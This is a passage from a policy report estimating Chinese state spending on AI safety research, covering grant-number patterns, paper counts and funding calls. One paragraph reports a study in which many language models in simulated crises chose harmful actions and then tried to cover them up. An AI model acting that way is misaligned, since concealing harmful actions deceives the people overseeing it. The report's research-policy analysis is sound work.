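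Public contracts might understate the PLA's spending on safety testing. A test that reveals how to fool a weapon is useful to an enemy, so the PLA has good reason to classify it. But large secret programs may spend most of their money on building new systems, in which case safety's share of the whole budget could be lower than its share of the public contracts.

Outsiders have trouble checking even the public documents. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite individual requests because they are sensitive. Reuters could not verify all of the PLA tenders it reported on, which were collected by Jamestown, a US research group.

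Research inside military units is usually done without a contract. If an NUDT professor and ten students spend a year on defences against manipulated images, the military pays their salaries and perhaps their computing costs without inviting bids. A procurement notice might appear only if they bought servers, and it would describe the servers rather than the research.

Civilian grants are the other large omission. The NSFC's explainable AI plan addresses poor robustness and explainability, the same weaknesses that worry the military authors, and the PLA can use any published results for free. Civilian and military projects also share researchers. Most of the 55 research institutions that won at least two of the 2023–24 contracts were civilian universities, so a team could develop a method with a civilian grant and then adapt it under a military contract, and only the contract would count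 as defence spending.

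## What do grant acknowledgements and publication counts reveal?

Publication counts show that Chinese frontier safety research has grown quickly and comes mostly from universities. Grant acknowledgements can link individual papers to the programs that helped fund them. But no study seems to have tabulated the funders of Chinese safety papers, so it is unclear what share of them the NSFC, the megaproject or the Key Research Program supported.

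Such a study would be fairly cheap. Interpreting it would be harder, because researchers often list grants that they won for other work.

### How to trace papers to programs

The study would take five steps:

1. Choose a set of papers, using a written rule for what counts as safety and what counts as Chinese.
2. Copy the funding note from the final version of each paper, and record which papers have none.
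3. Match each grant number to a program.
4. Sort the papers by topic, then sort the grants by topic wherever their titles are public.
5. Do the same for a set of ordinary Chinese AI papers and compare the two.

Small choices in the first step can change the result. For example, counting Hong Kong's universities as Chinese would probably lower the share of papers with mainland grants, because Hong Kong has its own research funder.

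The fourth step requires separate labels for the paper and the grant. If a paper about deceptive models lists a grant for research on that topic, the state knowingly paid for it. If the grant was for medical imaging, the researchers moved to the topic on their own.

The fifth step is easy to skip, but the result means little without it. The NSFC funds so much research that papers on any subject often acknowledge it. If 70 percent of Chinese safety papers did so, that would not show strong support for safety if 70 percent of Chinese papers on image recognition did too.

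### Reading the grant numbers

A grant number usually identifies the program and the year. The patterns below are mostly based on how grant numbers commonly appear in published papers rather than on an official key, so anyone relying on a match should check it against an award list.

| Number begins with or looks like | Program | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6, with eight digits | NSFC, Department of Information Sciences | The next two digits are the year, so 623 means 2023. A fourth digit of 7 usually means the General Program, and 0 a young scientist |
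| 7, with eight digits | NSFC, Department of Management Sciences | As above |
| 9, with eight digits | An NSFC major research plan, such as the one on explainable AI | The next two digits are the year |
| U | An NSFC joint fund | The next two digits are the year |
| 2018AAA01, 2020AAA01 | New Generation AI megaproject, early calls | The first four digits are the year |
| 2021ZD01, 2022ZD01 | New Generation AI megaproject, later calls | As above |
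| 2022YFB | Key Research Program | The letter after YF is a broad field, and B includes computing |
| 25&ZD230 | National Social Science Fund, major project | The first two digits are the year |

The last pattern does match an official record, the Peking University law school award mentioned earlier.

Suppose a 2026 paper on language models that deceive their users acknowledges three grants. The first is listed as "National Key R&D Program of China", but its number starts with 2022ZD01, which means it belongs to the AI megaproject. Papers often list megaproject grants under the other program's name, so an analyst who relied on the name alone would credit the wrong program.

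The second number starts with 6237, so it is probably a General Program grant from 2023, and the professor probably chose the topic. The third starts with U22, which marks a joint fund grant from 2022, so part of the money may have been private.

None of the three grant numbers shows the grant's value or purpose, and none includes F06, the NSFC's subject code for AI. Even if a team had won a grant in the January 2024 call on generative AI, the grant number wouldn't show whether the team had chosen the alignment direction or one of the other five.

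A search for "ZD" would mix neuroscience and philosophy with AI, because other megaprojects and the Social Science Fund also use those letters. Brain science grants use ZD02, and quantum technology grants use ZD03.

In the megaproject and the Key Research Program, a grant number ending in 00 usually refers to a whole project, while one ending in 01 or 02 refers to part of it. Counting all three as separate grants would count one project three times.

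### What affiliations can add

When a paper has no funding note, its authors' employers give a rough idea of who might have funded it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes several safety papers from early 2025 whose authors' employers include public institutes, universities and companies.

One of them, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, studies how people can supervise a system that is better at the work than they are. A person judges a critique of the system's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. In the paper's experiments, this was often easier and more accurate than judging the answer, although current models were bad at critiquing their own work in this way.

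This paper is clearly class 1 work (frontier risk and alignment). Its authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public institution, and at the social media company Xiaohongshu. The state therefore probably paid some of the salaries, but the affiliations don't show whether a grant or the academy's core budget funded the experiments, or whether they ran on the company's computers.

*Nuclear Deployed*, co-written by researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, is also in class 1. It put 12 language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up. The institutions may have paid for the runs from their general budgets.

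*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found that one main pattern and several smaller ones in a model's internal activity govern whether it refuses a request. Its authors come from City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft, so Hong Kong's government, the mainland government and Microsoft are all possible funders.

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, reports that a debate between two strong models helped a weaker model supervise a stronger one. It is also class 1 work and probably received no state funding.

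None of the megaproject and Key Research Program tasks described earlier was clearly in class 1, yet people at public institutions publish class 1 papers. Ordinary NSFC grants or core budgets presumably fund some of this work.

### Concordia AI's paper database

Concordia AI has produced the most detailed count of Chinese safety papers. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted papers and preprints on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors had made a "substantial contribution". Later editions continued the count.

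| Period | Papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | 13 (October 2023, under a looser rule) |
| About November 2023 to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 (May 2024) |
| 2024 average | About 18 | 24 (December 2024) |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 (July 2026 report) |

The last two rows come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), an article on Concordia AI's July 2026 edition. They are counts for single months, which can vary with conference deadlines, so they are not strictly comparable with the averages above them. Still, 57 is more than three times the 2024 average, and a deadline is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Interest has evidently grown since the end of 2024, when a steady number of papers through the year led Concordia AI to suggest that it might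 have levelled off.

The number of key groups is a weaker measure. A key group has at least one researcher listed among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. In Chinese computer science, as elsewhere, those are usually the people who guided the work. Concordia AI's first list used a less strict definition, which is why the number fell from 13 to 11 in early 2024 even though more groups had become interested.

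The later jump to 24 groups may partly reflect the database's longer coverage, which grew from about 13 months in May 2024 to 20 months that December. If the three papers could come from any time in the database, groups had longer to reach the threshold. The growth in papers is harder to explain this way.

Twenty of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition are at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one in ten papers. The number of company laboratories among the key groups rose from two to five during 2024.

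A group on the list may not be state-funded. Microsoft Research Asia was one of the 11 key groups in May 2024, and Microsoft presumably pays for most of its work. Concordia AI left ByteDance Research, another company team, off its map of groups because staff in the United States had done the safety research.

### What counts as a frontier safety paper?

Concordia AI's frontier safety category is wider than class 1 in some ways and narrower in others. It includes papers on alignment, robustness, evaluations, interpretability, hidden backdoors, watermarks and deepfake detection. In this report's classification, much of the robustness and backdoor work would be in class 3 (security of models and data), and deepfake detection would normally be in class 4 (content security and political value alignment).

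Some alignment papers fit two classes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES test, for example, covers both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

On the other hand, the database includes only research on large models and on AI models for science. *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that this excludes many relevant papers on smaller models. Interpretability is probably affected most. It made up a small part of the database in 2024, partly because much interpretability research uses smaller networks. The NSFC's research plan on explainable AI could therefore be producing useful papers that the database leaves out.

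The database is good for tracking how many Chinese researchers work on the safety of large models, but less suitable as a list of the research that state safety grants have funded.

### How China compares with other countries

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, covers every country and uses a broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that its staff had to write their own definition because the field has no authoritative journal or standard category. CSET analysts labelled articles by hand to test the definition and revised it several times. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the researchers chose not to limit the count to existential risks.

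In 2024, American authors had contributed to 40 percent of AI safety articles and Chinese authors to 12 percent, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*. Two further ETO studies, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and ETO's *The state of global AI research*, give figures for the most-cited tenth of each year's articles:

| Share of top-cited articles with authors from | United States | China | Europe |
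|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| All AI | 36% | 31% | 19% |

The American share was therefore nearly three times China's in safety research but only slightly larger in AI research as a whole. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, again ranked China second in the world in AI safety research and found that it had a smaller presence there than in other AI research. ETO calls its numbers "fuzzy estimates", so changes of a few points may not be meaningful.

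China's share of safety research is low even though it produces a lot of AI research. According to Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, Chinese authors appeared on roughly twice as many indexed AI papers as American authors by 2025. Language could explain part of the low safety share, because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Its count also leaves out most unpublished testing by companies and public institutions.

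Funding priorities could have caused the gap, but so could a preference for popular topics. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on an index of AI research in which mainland China concentrates most heavily on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. If safety wasn't yet popular, Chinese researchers might have avoided it whatever their grants allowed. Concordia AI's later numbers are consistent with this, since the papers multiplied once language models became the main topic in AI.

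Some individual institutions are also stronger than the national figures suggest. One ranking in ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 145 safety articles from Tsinghua, ahead of Carnegie Mellon with 126 and Stanford with 93. Tsinghua's articles averaged 163 citations each, compared with 366 for Carnegie Mellon's and 246 for Stanford's.

### Full and fractional counting

ETO credits Tsinghua with an article if at least one author works there. This is **full counting**, which gives every participant credit for the whole paper. **Fractional counting** divides the credit for each paper among its participants, so the total credit equals the number of papers.

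The choice between full and fractional counting matters a great deal in AI. Caixin reports that about 60 percent of AI papers involve more than one institution and 29.9 percent involve institutions in different countries. For a paper by one Chinese and two American universities, full counting adds one to each country's total, while fractional counting by institution adds a third to China's and two-thirds to America's.

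Funders raise the same problem. Take three safety papers with these notes:

- Paper A lists one NSFC grant.
- Paper B lists one NSFC grant and one megaproject grant.
- Paper C lists three NSFC grants, one megaproject grant and one city grant.

| Method | NSFC | Megaproject | City | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Fractional, divided by grant | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3 |
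| Fractional, divided by funder | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 3 |

Full counting credits the funders with six papers in total, although there are only three. Dividing the credit for each paper by grant favours the NSFC because its grants are small and a professor can hold several. Dividing it by funder avoids that, but gives a city's single small grant as much credit as all of the NSFC's support for paper C.

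Full counting best shows how many safety papers a program helped fund, while fractional counting is better for comparing programs. Neither measures how much money a program gave, since a megaproject grant worth tens of millions of yuan gets no more weight than an NSFC grant worth a few hundred thousand.

### What the acknowledgements get wrong

The most serious problem is that some or all of the grants a safety paper acknowledges may not have been for safety. If a student draws a stipend from a grant for traffic forecasting and writes a paper on jailbreaks, the professor has a good reason to list the grant, because more papers make the project look more productive to inspectors.

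A professor who won a four-year General Program grant in 2021 could still have been using it in 2025 to study language models that didn't exist when they applied. Papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore partly reflect what the state funded before ChatGPT, and new calls for alignment research might take several years to have much effect on the count.

These papers are still worth counting, because state money paid for safety research even if no official asked for it. The acknowledgement is good evidence that researchers in the program can change direction, but poor evidence that safety is a priority of the program. When the grant's title is public, comparing it with the paper's topic can show whether the grant was meant for safety research or the researchers changed direction.

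Counts based on acknowledgements can also be too low, because some state-funded papers don't name their funders. Many machine learning conferences review papers anonymously, and authors leave out their funding at that stage because a grant number could reveal who they are. Preprints often have no acknowledgement either, and some authors never add one.

Suppose that out of 100 Chinese safety papers, 40 list a state grant, 10 list only other funders and 50 have no funding acknowledgement. If a missing acknowledgement means no state grant, the state supported 40 percent of the papers. If the papers without acknowledgements resemble the others, it supported 80 percent. The true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. Using the final published versions instead of preprints would narrow this range, but probably not eliminate the uncertainty.

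Company papers usually have no grants to list, so a missing acknowledgement often means there was no grant. Treating these papers like university preprints would inflate the state's share, so it is better to report them separately. Papers written jointly by a company and a university belong in a third group, because a grant may have paid for only the university's part.

By contrast, a search for grant numbers can miss funding from state laboratories. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory pays for a paper from its core budget, the acknowledgement may name only the laboratory or no funder at all. The laboratory appears on about a tenth of all frontier safety papers, so this gap is large enough to distort a comparison between programs.

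Private donations are a less likely explanation for the missing notes. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote about the field for the newsletter ChinaTalk, as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits need a registered office or a Chinese partner before they can fund activities in the country. Scientific research of all kinds received 14.6 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) in Chinese donations in 2023, but the figures don't show whether any of it went to AI safety.

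Most of these errors would affect ordinary AI papers too, which is another reason to have a comparison group. If professors list irrelevant grants equally often in both sets, the habit won't create a false difference. The difference between the sets is therefore more trustworthy than the percentage in either. If the true percentages were 50 and 60, the study would need about 400 papers in each set to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At their April 2026 rate, Chinese researchers publish that many frontier safety papers in seven months.

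## How much does the Chinese state spend on AI safety research?

Chinese state bodies probably spend 50 million to 600 million yuan ($7 million to $86 million) a year on civilian research that makes AI safer, more reliable or harder to attack. Research on frontier risk and alignment probably gets 5 million to 100 million yuan ($700,000 to $14 million) of that. Known calls for proposals account for about 47 million yuan of the overall total, and the rest is inferred.

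### What the funders publish

For the main calls, the public record looks like this:

| Call | Total budget | Amount per project | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC special calls, 2024 | Yes | Yes, fixed or average | No full list known |
| AI megaproject, 2018 and 2020–2022 | Yes | Only for young scientists in 2022 | Unclear |
| AI megaproject, first batch of 2026 | No | No | Unclear |
| Cyberspace security governance, 2022 | Yes | Only for young scientists | No list known |
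| Shanghai large-model call, 2025 | Can be worked out | Yes, as a maximum | Partly, without amounts |

MOST published the 2020 megaproject guide on its website, including the total funding. It restricted the 2022 guide to registered users, although a copy with Peking University's watermark is online. The first 2026 guide is for "public" projects, but that does not necessarily mean outsiders can see the budget.

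Award lists may be easier to find than the table suggests. The web page for the 2022 cyberspace security guide has a menu heading for research fund disclosures, where MOST may have posted some awards.

Departmental budgets are public but too general to show spending on AI safety. The NSFC's 2026 budget has no line for AI. The central government's total science and technology budget for 2026 is 426.42 billion yuan ($61 billion), up 10 percent from 2025, according to *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (Chen, 2026). To estimate safety spending from that total, an analyst would have to guess AI's share of the budget and then safety's share of AI spending.

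### Earlier estimates of AI research spending

The most detailed estimate of Chinese government spending on AI research, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), is now seven years old and covers 2018. Much larger figures than its estimate were circulating at the time, including a US Air Force general's forecast that China would spend at least $70 billion on AI by 2020.

They took the finance ministry's spending figures and multiplied each part by an estimate of AI's share:

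| Part of government research | Spending in 2018 (yuan) | AI's share | AI spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion | 3–10% | 11–37 billion |
| Defence | Up to about 185 billion | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 billion |

The AI share for basic research was based on NSFC grants. A keyword search of a grant database found 1,268 AI grants, worth 3.1 percent of the NSFC money recorded there. In the NSFC's own figures for its General Program, AI's share was 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included.

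For applied research, Acharya and Arnold read the project descriptions in Key Research Program calls. Of 594 projects, only 22 explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or an AI method, but 85 met a looser definition that included robotics and "smart" systems. They had no project data for defence, so they took the science spending that the finance ministry had not assigned to any budget line, treated all of it as possibly military, and assumed that AI's share was similar to the civilian one.

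They estimated the total at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion and rated their certainty as very low. They were much more confident that spending was not in the tens of billions of dollars a year.

For the same year, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a far smaller figure of $138 million for civilian AI research. The team meant this as a lower bound, because they counted only projects they could identify in the NSFC, the Key Research Program and the megaprojects. AI made up 0.7 percent of the Key Research Program money they examined, compared with Acharya and Arnold's 3 to 13 percent.

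Most of that difference comes from the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues followed the US government's budget categories, under which a project counts as AI only if no other category, such as robotics or cybersecurity, fits it better. A project to protect AI models from attack could therefore count as cybersecurity and be left out of the AI total. In the US government's 2020 budget, $654 million was counted under AI by this method, and another $319 million of AI work was counted under other categories.

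Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total. The NSFC and the Key Research Program publish enough information to analyse, but together they accounted for only about 10 percent of the $60 billion that Chinese central and local governments spent on civilian research in 2018.

No later study seems to have repeated the exercise for research alone. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that government-led AI funding in China probably exceeds what the US federal and state governments invest, but that funding covers much more than research. The biggest recent number is a Bank of America forecast, reported by Tech Wire Asia (2025), that the Chinese government would put $56 billion into AI in 2025. It also covers much more than research, because it counts capital spending, such as the construction of data centers.

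Guidance funds, or state-backed venture capital funds, cause similar confusion. They have commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), with nearly a quarter going to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Acharya and Arnold left them out of their research total because companies may spend little of the investment on research. They also noted that the funds often raise much less than they announce and can take up to ten years to spend the money.

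There is no known published estimate of Chinese state spending on AI safety alone. The closest substitute is a qualitative assessment by Concordia AI that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. Sixth Tone reported this view soon after the NSFC announced its first generative AI call.

### Counting from the calls

The bottom-up estimate below adds up the relevant parts of each funding call. Few calls give a budget for each topic, so the estimate divides each call's money equally among its topics and then by the length of the grants. It includes only state money and puts each topic in its primary class.

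Three of the 12 directions in the NSFC's December 2024 call come under AI governance and safety, so they get a quarter of its 35 million yuan. That is 8.75 million yuan over two years, or about 4.4 million yuan ($625,000) a year. The two directions on more reliable data and learning methods add about 2.9 million yuan a year.

The 21 larger tasks in the 2022 cyberspace security program averaged about 17 million yuan each, or about 5.7 million yuan ($810,000) a year over three years. Two of these tasks are on protecting AI models.

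The NSFC's first generative AI call adds 500,000 yuan to the count for its alignment direction and another 500,000 yuan for evaluation. Shanghai's 2025 call adds up to 1 million yuan each for traceable models and for detecting AI-generated content, excluding the optional second phase. The megaproject's grants usually last three to five years and are counted here as lasting four.

In millions of yuan a year, the results are:

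| Call | Class 1: frontier risk and alignment | Class 2: reliability | Class 3: security | Class 4: content | Class 5: law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, January 2024 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| NSFC, December 2024 | – | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Megaproject, 2020 | – | 6.4 | 6.4 | – | – |
| Megaproject, 2021 | – | 6.4 | 6.4 | – | – |
| Megaproject, 2022 | – | – | – | – | 7.2 |
| Cyberspace security, 2022 | – | – | 11.3 | 6.3 | – |
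| Shanghai, 2025 | – | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| Beijing and Fujian | – | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | – |
| Total, rounded | 0.5 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 7 |

Classes 1 to 3 come to about 47 million yuan ($6.7 million) a year, and all five classes to 63 million ($9 million).

These grants did not all run at the same time. The table fits 2025 best, but the first NSFC grants ended that February and at least some of Shanghai's began only in November. The table is therefore closer to an estimate for a typical year in the mid-2020s than to a record of spending in any one year.

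The weakest assumption is that funding is divided equally among tasks. This assigns 28.8 million yuan to the law study in the 2022 megaproject guide, because the average includes tasks on chips and factory systems. Having a few lawyers run surveys and draft bills surely costs less. In the cyberspace program, the basic research task on distributed learning may also have cost less than the average.

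### How the total moves

Reasonable changes to the method have large effects on the total for classes 1 to 3:

| Change to the count | Million yuan a year |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Count only class 1 | 0.5 |
| Count only classes 1 and 2 | 20 |
| Count all five classes | 63 |
| Add projects that have safety as a secondary or possible aim | 58 |
| Assume megaproject grants last five years, or three | 42 or 55 |
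| Add the required matching funds | 78 to 91 |
| Leave out the megaproject and cyberspace security tasks | 10 |
| Add the 2026 hallucination task, at a guessed budget | 63 |

Counting secondary aims adds 11 million yuan, mostly from the general topics in the NSFC's explainable AI plan, at up to 8 million a year. For class 1, it raises the total from 0.5 million to about 2 million yuan ($290,000) by including the December 2024 direction that combines content detection with value alignment.

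MOST required applicants for the two relevant 2020 tasks to provide two yuan in matching funds for each yuan from the state. Applicants for the cyberspace task on assessing algorithms had to match state funding one to one. Together these rules add at least 31 million yuan a year, bringing the total to 78 million. If the 2:1 rule also applied to the 2021 task on privacy, the total would be 91 million. The guides don't show how much of the matching money came from companies, so 47 million is the safer figure for state spending.

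Nearly four-fifths of the 47 million yuan comes from megaproject and cyberspace security tasks that MOST designed before ChatGPT came out. Most of those grants have ended or soon will. If nothing replaced them, the visible total would fall to about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year.

A task on hallucination is replacing them, but its budget is unpublished and may be secret. The 2026 guide plans three two-year projects on detecting and repairing false scientific statements, out of up to 43 projects in the batch. If the batch had the same 472 million yuan as the 2022 call, split equally, each project would get about 11 million yuan. The three would then get 33 million, or about 16 million ($2.4 million) a year. With four yuan of matching funds for each yuan of state money, the task would be worth about 82 million yuan a year, more than everything in classes 1 to 3 in the table of calls.

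The NSFC's December 2024 call was worth only 17.5 million yuan a year in total, so it matters less that the NSFC reserved none of that money for the call's safety directions.

### What the calls leave out

The count excludes the NSFC's ordinary grants because researchers choose the topics themselves. The foundation awarded 37.07 billion yuan in 2025, according to Li Menghan. AI's share was 1 to 3 percent in 2018 and has probably grown since, perhaps to as much as 4 percent. If 0.5 to 2 percent of the AI money goes to safety, ordinary grants add roughly 2 million to 30 million yuan ($290,000 to $4.3 million) a year.

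Salaries could add more. Concordia AI counted 20 university groups among the 28 most active in frontier safety research. If each has five to ten state-paid people working on safety, at a cost of 300,000 yuan ($43,000) per person per year, the total would be 30 million to 60 million yuan ($4.3 million to $8.6 million) a year. Both the group size and the cost per person are guesses, and some of the total overlaps with the grants, which often pay for students. The estimate excludes government-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

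The number of papers also suggests that the calls miss much of the funding. At the rate Concordia AI found in April 2026, Chinese researchers publish about 680 frontier safety papers a year. The 47 million yuan comes to about 70,000 yuan ($10,000) per paper, which would cover less than three months of one person's time at the cost assumed above. The real figure would be lower, because much of the 47 million yuan paid for other work, such as research on sharing control of a car between a driver and a computer. Companies paid for some of the papers, but most of the active groups are at universities, and they must have funding from outside the known safety calls.

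### Estimating from the top down

The other approach is to multiply all state spending on AI research by safety's share of AI papers. Acharya and Arnold estimated that civilian spending on AI research was 11.7 billion to 39 billion yuan in 2018. Government science and technology spending has since grown by about half, from 832.7 billion yuan in 2018 to a budgeted 1.24 trillion in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). If spending on AI research grew at the same pace, it is now 17 billion to 58 billion yuan ($2.5 billion to $8.3 billion) a year.

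Caixin Global (2026) puts government research spending in 2023 at $133 billion, but it would be wrong to scale up the estimate with this figure. It has probably been adjusted for China's lower prices, so converting it at the market rate would overstate spending in yuan. At 7 yuan to the dollar, it comes to 931 billion yuan, more than twice the 437 billion that Acharya and Arnold used for 2018.

The Emerging Technology Observatory classifies about 2 percent of AI research worldwide as safety research. China's share of safety research is smaller than its share of AI research as a whole, so 0.5 to 2 percent is a reasonable estimate for safety's share of Chinese AI research. The observatory's definition of safety is closest to classes 1 to 3.

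The answer depends almost entirely on which AI spending the share is applied to:

| AI spending used | Yuan a year | Safety spending, at 0.5% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that Colvin and colleagues identified in 2018 | 1 billion | 5–19 million |
| Basic research only, scaled to 2025 | 1–3 billion | 5–60 million |
| All civilian research, scaled to 2025 | 17–58 billion | 87 million–1.2 billion |

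The last row is the standard top-down estimate, and its lowest value is almost twice the bottom-up 47 million. The row for basic research, however, fits the bottom-up count well. (Acharya and Arnold asked readers not to use the parts of their estimate separately, so this is only a check.)

The two methods' estimates therefore differ mainly on applied research and development, which makes up about 95 percent of the civilian AI total. Much of that money could go to robots, sensors and "smart" factories. Such projects may produce few papers, and there is no reason to think that 1 percent of a factory automation budget goes to safety just because 1 percent of papers are about it. A safety paper that tests an existing model on a few thousand questions also costs much less to produce than a new robot.

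The bottom-up count, by contrast, misses some safety spending. It includes only calls that describe safety work clearly enough to classify, and it covers only a handful of cities and provinces. Development funding can also pay for safety work that isn't labelled as such. If a hospital project spends a tenth of its budget on checking a diagnostic model for errors, the top-down method may include that spending, but a search of project titles will miss it.

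Paper shares are also a poor guide to who pays for research. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of papers that use AI in science, found that about 64 percent of the Chinese papers from 2023 to 2025 reported public funding, the highest share of any country group. Another 0.6 percent reported only private funding. Safety research probably depends less on the state, because companies such as Alibaba publish it themselves. About 3 percent of the Chinese papers acknowledged help with AI infrastructure, compared with about 12 percent in the European Union. If safety papers are similar, they would seldom mention free computing from a public data center.

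### The likely range

Putting the two methods together gives these ranges for civilian state spending, in millions of yuan a year:

| Definition | Visible in calls | Likely total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1: frontier risk and alignment | 0.5–2 | 5–100 | Very low |
| Classes 1 to 3: also reliability and security | 47–58 | 50–600 | Low |
| All five: also content rules, law and ethics | 63–73 | 65–800 | Very low |

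For classes 1 to 3, the low end assumes that the grants and salaries missing from the count roughly offset money that funders offered but never paid out. The high end is 1 percent of the largest estimate of civilian AI research spending. The true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of the range, because the high end assumes that safety gets as large a share of the money in factory and robot projects as it does of research papers.

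The range for class 1 rests mostly on a judgement about how many researchers the state funds. At 300,000 yuan each, 5 million yuan pays for about 17 researchers and 100 million for about 330, or fewer if they need a lot of computing. Fewer than 17 is hard to believe, given how many Chinese public institutions publish on alignment and deception. More than 330 is possible but would be surprising, because only one known topic in a national call is clearly in class 1, and it was one of six in a 3-million-yuan NSFC call.

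To estimate the range for all five classes, we added about a third to the range for classes 1 to 3, the same proportion as in the visible calls. This is a weak basis for the estimate, since public institutions could be doing a lot of content filtering work without advertising grants for it.

The evidence gives only rough limits on the total. Spending $1 billion a year on civilian AI safety research would take 12 percent of even the largest estimate of China's civilian AI research spending, and nothing in the calls or the publication record suggests a share that high. Spending on frontier work must exceed the 500,000 yuan a year that is clearly for class 1, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory alone tested 18 models for frontier risks in 2025.

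The core budgets of the government-backed laboratories are the largest unknown. Beijing-AISI's accounts could narrow the range for class 1 more than another dozen application guides would.

Safety spending through the NSFC's ordinary grants may be the easiest missing figure to estimate. The database that Acharya and Arnold searched had titles and abstracts for $3.8 billion of NSFC grants starting in 2018. If it also covers recent years, someone could search it for terms such as alignment, deception and interpretability, then read the abstracts to remove false matches.

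The total for the 2026 megaproject batch is also missing, as are the topics of the 2023 and 2024 calls and the first batch of 2025. If each included one ordinary safety task, each task would add roughly 6 million yuan a year.

These ranges all exclude defence. Applying the same 0.5 to 2 percent to Acharya and Arnold's estimate of military AI research would add 9 million to 380 million yuan ($1.3 million to $54 million) a year. Because their estimate is a guess about secret spending and the percentages come from civilian papers, the result shows only that military work could be anywhere from a negligible to a large part of the national total.

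## Is state money moving towards alignment and frontier risk?

There is little public evidence that state money is moving towards alignment and frontier risk. Since 2024, China's leaders have talked much more about keeping AI under human control, and regulators have written this aim into frameworks and guidelines. But only one topic in any known national call is clearly in class 1 (frontier risk and alignment), and the NSFC announced that call in December 2023, before any of the political signals described below. Laboratories may have moved some of their core budgets towards frontier risk, but outsiders would not see this.

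### What leaders promised and what followed

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic goals about once every five years. The Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, which it grouped with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The clearest response came from the standards body TC260, which published its first risk framework that September. In January 2025 it released a draft list of possible standards, some on loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. Shanghai and Beijing opened safety institutes in July and September 2024, but planning for both probably began before the plenum because institutes take time to set up.

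The safety part of the NSFC's December 2024 call is the only known research funding that might be a response to the plenum, and the timing fits. But the NSFC had already asked for alignment research six months before the plenum, so it could easily have issued the second call without it.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He also promised tax incentives, government procurement and financing for AI development, but for safety he offered laws, policies and ethical guidelines. No funding call for research on early warning or emergency response is known to have followed. The megaproject's first 2025 batch, which opened that November, could have included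 one, but its topics are unknown.

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI found the plan's safety proposals detailed but couldn't tell how China would carry them out. At the same event, Premier Li Qiang backed the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might one day fund safety work. No domestic research call has been linked to the plan.

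The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, matters more for funding because officials use five-year plans to set budgets. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI and finds safety provisions in several sections. In the plan, the government promises to manage risks over the whole life of an AI system and to strengthen security assessments, but the only specific risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The plan focuses on putting AI to use, whereas the previous one treated it mainly as a field of scientific research. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the wider AI Plus initiative, which the draft plan made a top national priority, aims to bring AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

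The 2026 research calls fit that emphasis. *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (University of Marburg, 2026) describes a spring NSFC call in which many projects use generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The megaproject's June tasks, including the one on hallucination, also centred on AI for science.

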